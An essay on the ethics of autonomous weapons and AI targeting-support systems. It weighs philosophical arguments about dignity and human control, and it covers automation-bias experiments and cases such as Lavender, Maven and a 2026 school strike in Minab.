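Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) says that someone like Max is reduced to data points. Sensors register data such as weight, heat and movement, an algorithm compares them with a target profile, and if they match, the weapon attacks without seeing a human being. This is accurate, but much of it also applies to Otto, whom the operator knew only as a small grey figure on a screen. Software can also label a shape as human, but the operator, unlike the software, knows what that means, for example that somebody may be waiting at home for that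 person.

It is hard to argue from "dignity" because, as Leveringhaus notes, people on both sides of the debate about assisted suicide appeal to it. Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means gives the word a clearer sense, and explains why Tim wrongs the civilians he bombs to frighten their government into surrendering. But Leveringhaus doubts that the principle gives Max much protection. Walzer calls combatants the human instruments of their state, and it is usually permissible to kill them to weaken that state. If so, Max and Otto had little protection of this kind to lose.

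This reply proves less than it seems to, because Max keeps some protection even as an instrument. An army that may kill him may not torture him after capturing him. Leveringhaus accepts some limits, such as the ban on blinding lasers, and says it would be excessive to burn a man to death when a bullet would stop him. But those limits concern what a weapon does to its victim's body, and the two missiles had the same physical effect. Anyone who thinks the attack wronged Max therefore has to find the wrong in the attacker's attitude to him, or in the lack of one.

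### Respect between enemies

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow starts from *War and Massacre* (1972), in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to other people, even killing them, we must aim at them as subjects, responding to the person and not merely to a situation. Sparrow takes this to mean that even enemies stand in a relationship with each other. Attackers maintain this relationship by recognising that the other person might have a right not to be attacked, and by looking for the facts that settle whether he does.

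The operator did this when she asked herself whether Otto was a soldier. Sparrow argues that when software selects Max, nobody has that relationship to him, and in a sense nobody decides that he should die.

Sparrow also gives the obvious reply. If the machine is not a moral agent, we can think of it as a tool, and the relationship then holds between Max and the officer who released it. The officer has never seen Max, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away hasn't seen the victims either, and a soldier who lays a mine doesn't know who will step on it. Sparrow adds that the comparison might make us think worse of mines and cruise missiles. He also notes that the more people defend autonomous weapons by praising their ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the weapons only carry out the officer's intentions. Still, he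 accepts that some weapons under development would probably have no agency.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that Sparrow may have missed Nagel's point, which was mostly about the grounds for choosing whom to attack. Attacking a man because he has become a soldier respects him in a way that attacking him for his ethnicity does not. Software that picks out Max because he is an armed guard at a military dump seems to meet that standard as well as the operator does. Nagel also wanted the attack to express an attitude towards the person attacked. Software has no attitudes, but the officer who told it to attack armed guards has one towards Max as a guard.

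Sparrow then falls back on a more modest argument. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead man, even though he feels nothing. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention, but the duty to respect the dead remains when conventions change. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt in a similar way. As evidence, he cites a 2013 survey in which many Americans were hostile to letting robots kill people. This argument also lets him answer the point about identical missiles. The officer who killed Max used a robot and the operator who killed Otto did not, so they used different means even though the wounds were the same.

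Unlike the earlier arguments, this one identifies something that Max lacked, a death that people generally regard as fit for a human being. But the evidence is thin, because people can be hostile to killer robots simply because they expect them to malfunction. Leveringhaus also warns that disgust is a poor guide to ethics. Skerker and colleagues add that other weapons with a reputation for being evil in themselves, like poison gas, cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons don't. Sparrow concedes that if armies start using autonomous weapons, the revulsion may fade, as it did with artillery and submarines, and that his argument would then no longer hold. He suspects that outrage will grow instead. Still, an argument that could fail within a few years, as people get used to the weapons, is weaker than the one most people have in mind when they speak of dignity.

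### Killing for the right reasons

Strawser, who argued for a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft, also co-wrote a well-known argument against autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that people who kill in war should do it for the right reasons, and that machines can't do anything for a reason. Strawser's two positions are compatible because a drone operator can act for the right reasons.

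They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country full of them invades his own, he enlists, obeys all the rules and kills scores of lawful targets, all out of hatred. They also imagine a sociopath who enlists. He takes no pleasure in killing, but he doesn't care at all about the harm to his victims. Most people would rather their army didn't recruit either man, even if each killed exactly the people a decent soldier would have killed.

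The machine resembles the sociopath. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to treat a fact as counting in favour of an action. The operator killed Otto because Otto was guarding shells that would kill other people. The same fact about Max led the software to fire, but the software did not treat it as a reason.

Purves and colleagues think this counts against using such weapons, but that saving enough lives could outweigh it. They also accept the odd consequence that a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that does not apply to ordinary mines, because only the discriminating mine chooses whom to kill. They would weigh that objection against the number of civilians the mine spared.

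Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in their later paper with Skerker that if machines can't kill for the right reasons, they can't kill for the wrong ones either. By this standard, Max would have had the better death if the operator had been a racist who hated Otto's people. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, concludes that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reasons are preferable to ordinary soldiers, who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones.

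Whether that follows depends on how much the wrong reasons matter. Suppose that nine soldiers in ten fire for the right reasons and one fires out of hatred, and that a killing by machine counts as neutral. Then machines are better overall only if hatred makes a killing worse by more than nine times as much as good reasons make it better. That could well be true, because it is hard to see how the operator's reasons benefited Otto, whereas a man has an obvious complaint against someone who kills him because of his race. But if good reasons don't make a killing any better, Max was no worse off for being killed without them.

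Perhaps the reasons were those of the people who used the weapon. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard rejects both this argument and Sparrow's. He holds that an autonomous weapon makes no real decisions and only carries out conditional orders that people have written in advance. The officer who sent the drone to Max's dump wanted to keep the shells from reaching the front, which is as good a reason as the operator had. Many operators would say that they fired because they were ordered to, so the officer's reasons matter in Otto's death too.

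The operator judged that the reason applied to this man, whereas the officer could judge only that it would probably apply to whoever the software found. But gunners who shell a position don't judge each soldier there either, so not everybody who dies in war can be entitled to such a judgment.

### What soldiers permit one another to do

Skerker and colleagues replace the demand for good reasons with a theory about permission. Killing someone normally violates his rights, so they ask how one soldier comes to have permission to kill another. Their argument has five steps.

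1. In taking on the role, soldiers give up their claim not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers who keep to the rules of war. Because the enemy's soldiers do the same, each side can defend its country without wronging the other.
2. Only someone who can have duties can hold a permission like this. That takes an understanding of what a life is worth to the person living it, and of why moral rules differ from the rules of a game.
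3. A machine can't have this understanding, because it has no life of its own to value and no death to fear.
4. Soldiers can't hand the permission on to a machine. Similarly, an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm.
5. An officer who releases the weapon on Max therefore wrongs him, although the same officer could have shot him without doing so.

On this theory, Max was not killed by someone with permission to kill him. If the missile had only wounded him, he could reasonably have resented the officer, whereas Otto could not reasonably have resented the operator.

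The theory can accommodate the fact that soldiers often kill without thinking about the victim. A pilot who bombs coordinates from high altitude probably doesn't have the value of human life in mind. Leveringhaus treats this as a serious problem for anyone who demands that killers appreciate that value, but Skerker and colleagues require only that they be able to. The operator may have been thinking about something else when she killed Otto, but she was able to understand what she was doing. By the same standard, they think an army would wrong its enemies by sending children, trained dogs or sociopaths to fight them.

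The argument that killing must be decided by someone who understands it is harder to defend when applied to simple machines. Its proponents accept that a weapon too crude to follow the rules of war by itself is only a tool, like a rifle, and that the person using it does the killing. They object only once the weapon can apply those rules at least as well as soldiers do. This implies that an officer would wrong Max, the target, by using the better machine but not the worse one, if both identified him correctly.

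The fourth step is the most doubtful. A patient can permit a surgeon to operate with a robot, even one that sets the depth of its own cuts. The robot needs no permission of its own because the surgeon has it. Soldiers could likewise permit enemy officers to attack them with machines, and might want to if the machines were better at detecting surrender. Skerker and colleagues answer that once the weapon picks its own targets, the officer no longer counts as the one targeting Max. But the patient's permission would cover the cut whether the surgeon or the robot set its depth, so it isn't clear why a soldier's permission couldn't work the same way. Nobody has actually signed this agreement, and Skerker and colleagues justify it partly by its benefits to both sides. It is therefore hard to rule out a version that would benefit them more.

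The theory also depends on the view that soldiers on both sides have equal permission to kill, which Walzer's critics reject. Skerker and colleagues reply that they mainly want to explain why so many people find these weapons grotesque, and that the reason may be that people believe in the equality of soldiers, whether or not that belief is correct. One of the three admits to not feeling that it is worse to be killed by a robot than by a terrorist.

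### Moral receptiveness

If, as Eggert worries, a machine can't have duties, perhaps programmers could still design it to behave as though it did. She compares such a machine to someone in a sealed room who answers moral questions by looking them up in a rulebook. The comparison adapts the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but produces correct Chinese sentences by following instructions. Eggert thinks that even if all the answers from the moral room were right, something she calls *moral receptiveness* would be missing. It has three components.

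- **Perceiving moral features as moral.** The operator can see that killing Otto is a grave matter, as well as that he is a soldier.
- **Reasoning about them.** She can weigh them against each other and explain the result, including in situations that her training never covered, such as a boy arriving with Otto's dinner.
- **Caring about the answer.** She wants to get the decision right, and the thought that she might be getting it wrong troubles her.

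Eggert holds that we owe it to one another to leave serious moral decisions to those who are at least capable of wanting to do the right thing. This is why we wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a criminal court judge. She doesn't claim that every decision requires this receptiveness, since a machine can sort the recycling, and she leaves open exactly which decisions do. She doesn't think it counts against her view that some people lack it, because we shouldn't entrust serious moral decisions to them either.

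Reasoning is the component with the clearest practical value, because a machine that can't reason about the boy and his dinner may kill him. But no boy came to either dump, and both checks gave the right answer, so a lack of reasoning made no difference to Max. The other two components, perceiving and caring, would not have changed what happened to him either.

Sometimes a hidden failure of this kind does seem to wrong a person. Suppose a juror tosses a coin and votes to convict a man who is in fact guilty. The man would have been convicted anyway, and he never finds out about the coin. Many people would still say the juror wronged him, because he was entitled to have someone consider his case. This is probably the best comparison for those who think the attack wronged Max, but it is imperfect in two ways. First, the coin toss had nothing to do with the evidence, while the software examined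 the evidence as carefully as the operator did. Second, a defendant has a right to a hearing, but an enemy guard does not, and Otto did not get one either.

The officer may instead have wronged people in general rather than Max in particular. Eggert describes the duty as something we all owe to each other, so a society could break it by building killers that can't care about killing, even if no individual victim ends up worse off. This position is coherent, but it gives up the claim many people find most compelling, that the machine does something terrible to the person it selects.

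Eggert also sees a risk in explaining the wrongness of killing by the killer's state of mind. Most people think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. If pushing him is wrong partly because of the attitude toward him that it involves, a robot with no attitudes might be permitted to push him. She suggests we could avoid this implication by focusing on the rights of the people who might get hurt.

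### If the target's liability settles it

Some philosophers base the permission to kill on the target's liability to attack. If the target is liable, nothing in the killer's mind can change that. A police dog that killed a gunman about to shoot a child would not wrong him, even though the dog does not understand justice.

Even an account of dignity need not consider the killer's mind. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes a basic standard for attacks in a just war. An attack must be militarily necessary, and it must distinguish combatants from non-combatants, not target non-combatants, and minimize incidental harm to them. A weapon meets the standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would, whatever goes on inside it. By that standard, Max was treated no worse than Otto.

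Even if Max was liable to be killed, an army could still wrong him by broadcasting his death as entertainment. So those who believe in respect can accept that he was liable and still object to how he was killed. They then have to explain why being selected by a machine is more like having one's death broadcast than like being killed by an artillery shell, and Sparrow's appeal to convention is the best answer they have. If Max was not liable, neither was Otto, and both attacks were wrong for the same reason.

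### Machines that might understand

The objections from reasons, permission and receptiveness all assume that the weapon doesn't understand killing. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, agrees about existing systems, from ChatGPT to an armed Korean sentry robot, and calls them tools of the people and states that use them. But she defines moral agents by abilities such as deliberating, reflecting on their own reasons and acting on the result. She thinks that organisations such as states can be moral agents, and criticises theorists who try to show that a state is an agent by attributing consciousness to it. On her account, a machine might one day be a moral agent too.

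Skerker and colleagues require much more. A machine would need a life that mattered to it and some sense that it could lose that life. If engineers ever built such a machine, Max's killer would understand what killing him meant. The army would also have something close to a soldier, and it would have to ask whether it was entitled to send that soldier to kill and perhaps to die.

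## When a human approves but does not decide

An intelligence officer opens a list of two hundred buildings, which software compiled overnight from satellite pictures, intercepted calls and old records and ranked by priority. The first entry is a photograph of a building labelled as a weapons store. The officer checks that the coordinates match and clicks to approve, and an hour later an aircraft destroys the building.

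Militaries use the term *decision-support systems* for programs such as those that list possible targets for an officer to approve. Because the officer approves each target, the software nominally complements her. But if she would approve whatever came first on the list, the software selects the target and she only authorizes it. These systems are not weapons, but they can replace a soldier's judgement as completely as a drone that finds its own targets.

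### How a recommendation becomes a decision

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, distinguishes three uses of these systems: describing a situation, for example by putting reports from many sensors on one map; predicting what will happen; and prescribing what to do about it. An officer given a ranked list of buildings to bomb has much less left to work out than one given a map.

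Suppose the software searched 10,000 buildings to produce its list of 200. The officer never sees the other 9,800, and for each building on the list she sees only the evidence the software attached. If a clinic moved into the first building last year and the move is recorded in another database, she can't learn about it from her screen.

The ranking narrows her choice further. If there are enough aircraft for fifty strikes and she rejects five entries as she works down the list, all fifty strikes will hit buildings among the first fifty-five. She may feel that she is choosing the targets because she sometimes rejects one, but the ranking has determined nearly all of them.

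The person approving targets also has less time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software. With Maven, twenty people matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. If each team handled 1,000 targets in a day and everyone worked twelve hours, a team of 2,000 would have 24 hours of staff time for each target, and a team of twenty would have about 14 minutes. Much of the time saved was probably spent on clerical work, and losing it does no harm. But some of it might have been spent discussing a second analyst's doubts or calling someone who knew the town.

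To test whether officers are really deciding, a military could slip known false targets into the list of recommendations and count how many the officers reject. Airport security services do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. This is a better test than counting how often officers reject recommendations overall, because if 99 recommendations in a hundred are right, a careful officer should approve 99.

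An officer's ability to catch the software's errors depends on whether she has information it lacked. Suppose an officer in the loop reviews 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. If she has fresh pictures and her own sources, she might miss five of the errors, but if she is looking at the same outdated picture as the software, she might miss 45.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

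*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested for it in a simulation of drone strikes. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and its opinions were in fact random.

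When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the laboratory changed their answers 58.3% of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67.3% of the time. In the laboratory, 72.1% of first answers were right, but only 53.8% of final answers were right after the robot disagreed. Looking human made little difference, since people still changed 65.1% of their answers when a machine gave its opinion in a text box.

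These numbers are alarming, but the participants weren't a military sample, and they couldn't check the advice because the picture no longer contained the answer when it was shown again. Someone who half remembers a symbol and assumes the robot has a better memory isn't foolish to defer to it. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to resemble real targeting.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people more information on which to base their answers. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. Each participant answered, usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then switch. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch on its advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least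 background in AI and 16% for those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the military personnel who would do such a task, but newer evidence counts against this. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed the AI to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

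The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the civilians switched almost equally often for both. Military training might explain this difference, but the study can't establish that, because the cadets also knew more about AI and the civilians had answered three years earlier.

The two kinds of experiment aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that people resist bad advice much better when they can check it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives another reason not to generalise from the most alarming results. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the other studies used people recruited online,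 who had little reason to take care. But an expert reviewing targets at the end of a twelve-hour shift may not take much care either.

People can also trust a machine too little. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, though the measure doesn't distinguish distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

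Identifying a target is partly a matter of fact, but advice can also influence people's values. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with an adviser for three months, 41 with a humanoid robot and 21 with a person. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians would die in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even though more civilians would die, and 30 cadets changed their answers. That was 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human.

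The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more soldiers died, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. Still, the result makes it hard to blame the machine itself. Whoever writes the recommendation has considerable influence over the person who approves it, even on how much a civilian's life should count.

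### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these incidents partly to failures in the systems that track aircraft and tell friend from enemy, and partly to an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings.

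The Tornado shootdown is a clear case of a crew approving an attack while deciding very little. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They believed a missile was coming straight at them. They couldn't see the aircraft and had little except the system's label to judge it by.

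Most people in that position would have fired. A more sceptical crew might have spared the Tornado, but they would have been killed if the label had been right. The people who chose the classification rules and sent a crew to war with so little other information had much more influence over what happened than the person who approved the launch.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Kahn and colleagues write that the Israeli army has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza and to search large databases of suspected combatants. The best-known account of Lavender is the journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 article *Lavender* in +972 Magazine. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found it right about 90% of the time. One said he spent about twenty seconds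 on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man.

The Israeli army denied that it used an AI system to identify militants. It said that its software was a tool for analysts and that they had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that reviews lasted seconds was probably wrong. They interpret the army's use of Lavender as reflecting the levels of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

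The dispute matters for judging the individual officers, but if commanders set the level of confidence, they made a decision about who might die. If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were listed wrongly. A commander who accepts that error rate has made a very large macro-choice, in Leveringhaus's sense. Unless a later reviewer has the time and evidence to identify those 3,700 people, nobody makes a real decision about each of them. Blaming the algorithm would understate the commander's responsibility, since the commander could have demanded more certainty.

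### Maven and the school at Minab

American forces used Maven throughout the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single view of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and suggested how to attack and with which munitions. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month.

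Strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in which an American official and another person familiar with the targeting said the initial investigation pointed to an American strike. The probable cause was an intelligence error.

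The error seems to have been avoidable. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information placed a school on the site. Air Force Times adds that the school had its own website. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but people missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share the information.

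Maven's role in the strike is still disputed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. A French account of Bloomberg's reporting, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, lists bad intelligence, old pictures and overuse of Maven as contributing causes. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the school as a target, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

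These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final call. He may well be right, but Maven may still have recommended the school. Semafor points out that people who checked the site only against old information would probably have seen nothing wrong with the target. If the people who approved it did only that, they were like Holbrook's participants looking at a picture without its symbol, and their approval recorded who was responsible but did little to protect the children.

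This kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at its old address. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the main danger of AI in targeting is that it amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions under which people make judgments. At Minab, the most likely example of such a change is the pace of attacks. An army that attacks 1,000 targets in a day has to trust its files, which makes every old mistake in them more dangerous.

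Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decided. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has tightened its procedures since Minab and used more AI to verify intelligence. This might work better than adding another person to click "approve". Software that compares this year's satellite pictures with those on file could have flagged the new walls and given a reviewer a reason to say no. But people would still have to look at the warning and have time to act on it. Lawfare notes that the Pentagon had previously hired about 166 people to help reduce civilian harm, and describes Minab as the sort of mistake they were working to prevent.

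### What meaningful human control requires

Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase *meaningful human control* for what a person must contribute for an approval to be more than a formality. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives the most influential account of it and sets two conditions.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to behave differently when the morally relevant facts are different, in line with the reasons of the people who design and use it. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may hold them morally responsible for its effects.

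If an army intends to attack only military sites, then its targeting system, including the people in it, should stop a strike when the target turns out to be a school. One terrible mistake doesn't prove that the system fails to track this reason, because no army responds perfectly to the facts. But a procedure that doesn't require anyone to compare old pictures with new ones can't respond to a change in a building's use, however many people approve the strike. The tracing condition would also require somebody to have understood how old the information was and the possible consequences of relying on it.

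Neither condition requires a person to approve each target. A ship's gun in automatic mode might meet both, if it reliably attacks only incoming missiles and the officer who switches it on understands it. On this account, a robot that replaces soldiers can therefore be under meaningful human control while one that complements them is not. That seems right for preventing mistakes, but it will not satisfy someone who values the chance to spare a lawful target, because a system can respond perfectly to an army's reasons without anyone being able to show mercy.

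The tracking condition is also vaguer than it looks. An unguided shell responds to nothing once it leaves the barrel, so we can say that a gunner controls it only if we count the gunner and the observers as part of the system and judge that system at the moment of firing. The commander who releases a weapon into a valley at noon could ask to be judged the same way. As with the mortar, the difference is how much can change before the strike, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions don't specify how much change is too much.

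Bode prefers to discuss human agency rather than control. She argues that agency in these systems is *distributed*, meaning that it arises from people and machines working together, and either can have the larger share. The earlier objection to hybrid agency applies here too, but her practical point doesn't depend on the theory. She warns that a person placed at the end of the process may be "ornamental rather than meaningful", and that focusing on that person distracts from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. The errors at Minab seem to have begun there.

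### When software gathers the evidence

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that newer software agents could make a human's final approval almost worthless. These agents are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent breaks a goal into steps, uses sensors and other programs to carry them out, and checks the results until it has finished.

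In her example, a commander tells the agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. Older software would have needed someone to program that goal in advance. The agent can work out what to look for by interpreting the order and setting itself smaller tasks. It might notice that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes. It also decides whether to send another drone and when to consult a person, and it may change its approach because of what happened on an earlier mission.

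Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Human judgement matters in an attack only if it helps to explain why this target was hit and not another.
2. What explains this, apart from the general aim of the mission, is mostly which evidence somebody gathered and how they interpreted it.
3. If an agent gathers and interprets the evidence, people no longer supply that part of the explanation.
4. A person who then approves the target is "little more than window-dressing".

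She compares the person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer never mentioned the video that proves the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but we would look at what the officer left out to explain the mistake.

The comparison fits an officer who has fourteen minutes and a summary, but not every officer who uses such software. A prosecutor can ask for the whole file, and an officer who can open the original pictures and has time to study them may find the equivalent of the video. Tossell and colleagues recommend that systems giving moral advice present competing values together, and designers could also help by requiring a targeting agent to list the evidence for and against each target side by side. An officer with such a list might be better informed than many who relied on human staff.

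Davidovic would answer that nobody can supervise so much processing in real time without another AI system to interpret it. That is probably true of following every step the agent takes, but an officer can ask for a recent photograph of the building without doing so. So her third premise is too strong as a general claim. How much the person contributes depends on the software and how much time commanders allow.

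Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far armies have gone in using such agents to combine intelligence. But they are moving in that direction. In its AI strategy of January 2026, which she quotes, the Pentagon promises to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Decoder reports that Palantir had embedded Claude, Anthropic's language model, in Maven.

She argues that armies can't justify using agents in this way now or in the foreseeable future, but she rejects a ban as unrealistic. She wants governments to stop treating human judgement as their main safeguard, to test the systems much harder, and to build in some limits that no language model interprets. Her advice about testing is sound whether or not her argument succeeds. Armies should also test the people who approve targets, by putting false targets in the list, because nobody can tell from an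 organisation chart whether those people are actually making the decisions.

### The rules in December 2026

The main American rule, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It doesn't require a human in the loop. Because it covers weapons, it barely applies to software that recommends a building for somebody else to bomb.

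The United Nations talks leave a similar gap. According to Davidovic, the working text of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. Kahn and colleagues note that the May 2025 version also included a provision for states to detect and reduce automation bias. But the characterization agreed by the expert group in September 2026 covers weapons that can attack without intervention by a human operator. An army can keep a weapon outside that characterization by having someone approve each target, even if that person approves every one. The talks still have no mandate to negotiate binding rules.

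By October 2024, nearly sixty countries had endorsed a separate, legally non-binding political declaration on military AI. Under the declaration, states should train personnel well enough to reduce automation bias.

In November 2026 President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Either wording could cover the officer with her list of two hundred buildings, even if she lacked the time or information to reject any of them.

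## Whether saving lives justifies replacement

Several critics of autonomous weapons, including Leveringhaus, Purves and Strawser, accept that saving enough lives could justify using them. Defenders think they can meet this standard. To meet it, they must show whose lives the weapons would save, and that remote control would not save the same people.

### Arkin's machines without fear or anger

The best-known defence is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Arkin thinks robots could behave better in war than soldiers, who are often frightened, angry or looking for revenge, though he doesn't expect robots to behave perfectly.

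When a car drives towards a checkpoint without slowing down, a soldier who waits to find out whether the driver is a bomber or just confused may die, so the soldier shoots. A robot could wait, because losing it costs only money. This is Arkin's first reason, and I think his best. He adds that robots can have sensors that see through walls, can combine information from many sources faster than people can, and needn't have fear or anger. They also needn't be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example is the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner. A robot working beside soldiers could also report any crimes it recorded, and soldiers who knew this might commit fewer.

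Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, and 17% agreed with treating all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Angry soldiers were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone, which supports Arkin's point about emotion. But "mistreatment" included unnecessary property damage, so the survey doesn't measure how often soldiers killed people unlawfully, which is the rate a robot would have to improve on.

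Two of Arkin's reasons don't favour autonomous weapons in particular. The operator of a remote-controlled robot can also let the car come closer, and an unarmed robot with a camera can record crimes.

In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe software meant to keep an armed robot within the rules. Engineers write each rule as a logical constraint. If the robot's plan would break one, the governor prompts the planning software to find another plan and warns the operator. But a rule against firing near hospitals would work only if the robot could recognise a hospital, and Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

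Arkin is also more cautious than his reputation suggests. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he says there may be a moral duty to use robots if they turn out to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. But he would use them only alongside soldiers and in narrow kinds of situations, and he supports a moratorium until they meet international standards. He describes his own laboratory's work as "baby-steps".

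### Riesen's argument against a ban

The philosopher Erich Riesen's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA in 2022, extends Strawser's duty to spare soldiers unnecessary lethal risk. The argument doesn't require robots to outperform humans.

1. States should not expose their soldiers to unnecessary risks of death, psychological harm or moral guilt.
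2. An autonomous weapon that obeyed the laws of war as well as a piloted drone would reduce the last two risks, because fewer people would be making decisions to kill.
3. No other feasible method would reduce them as much.
4. States would therefore have strong reasons to use such a weapon, and they already have strong reasons to develop it.

Riesen concludes only that governments shouldn't ban the weapons now. He doesn't claim that using them would be right once we have considered everything.

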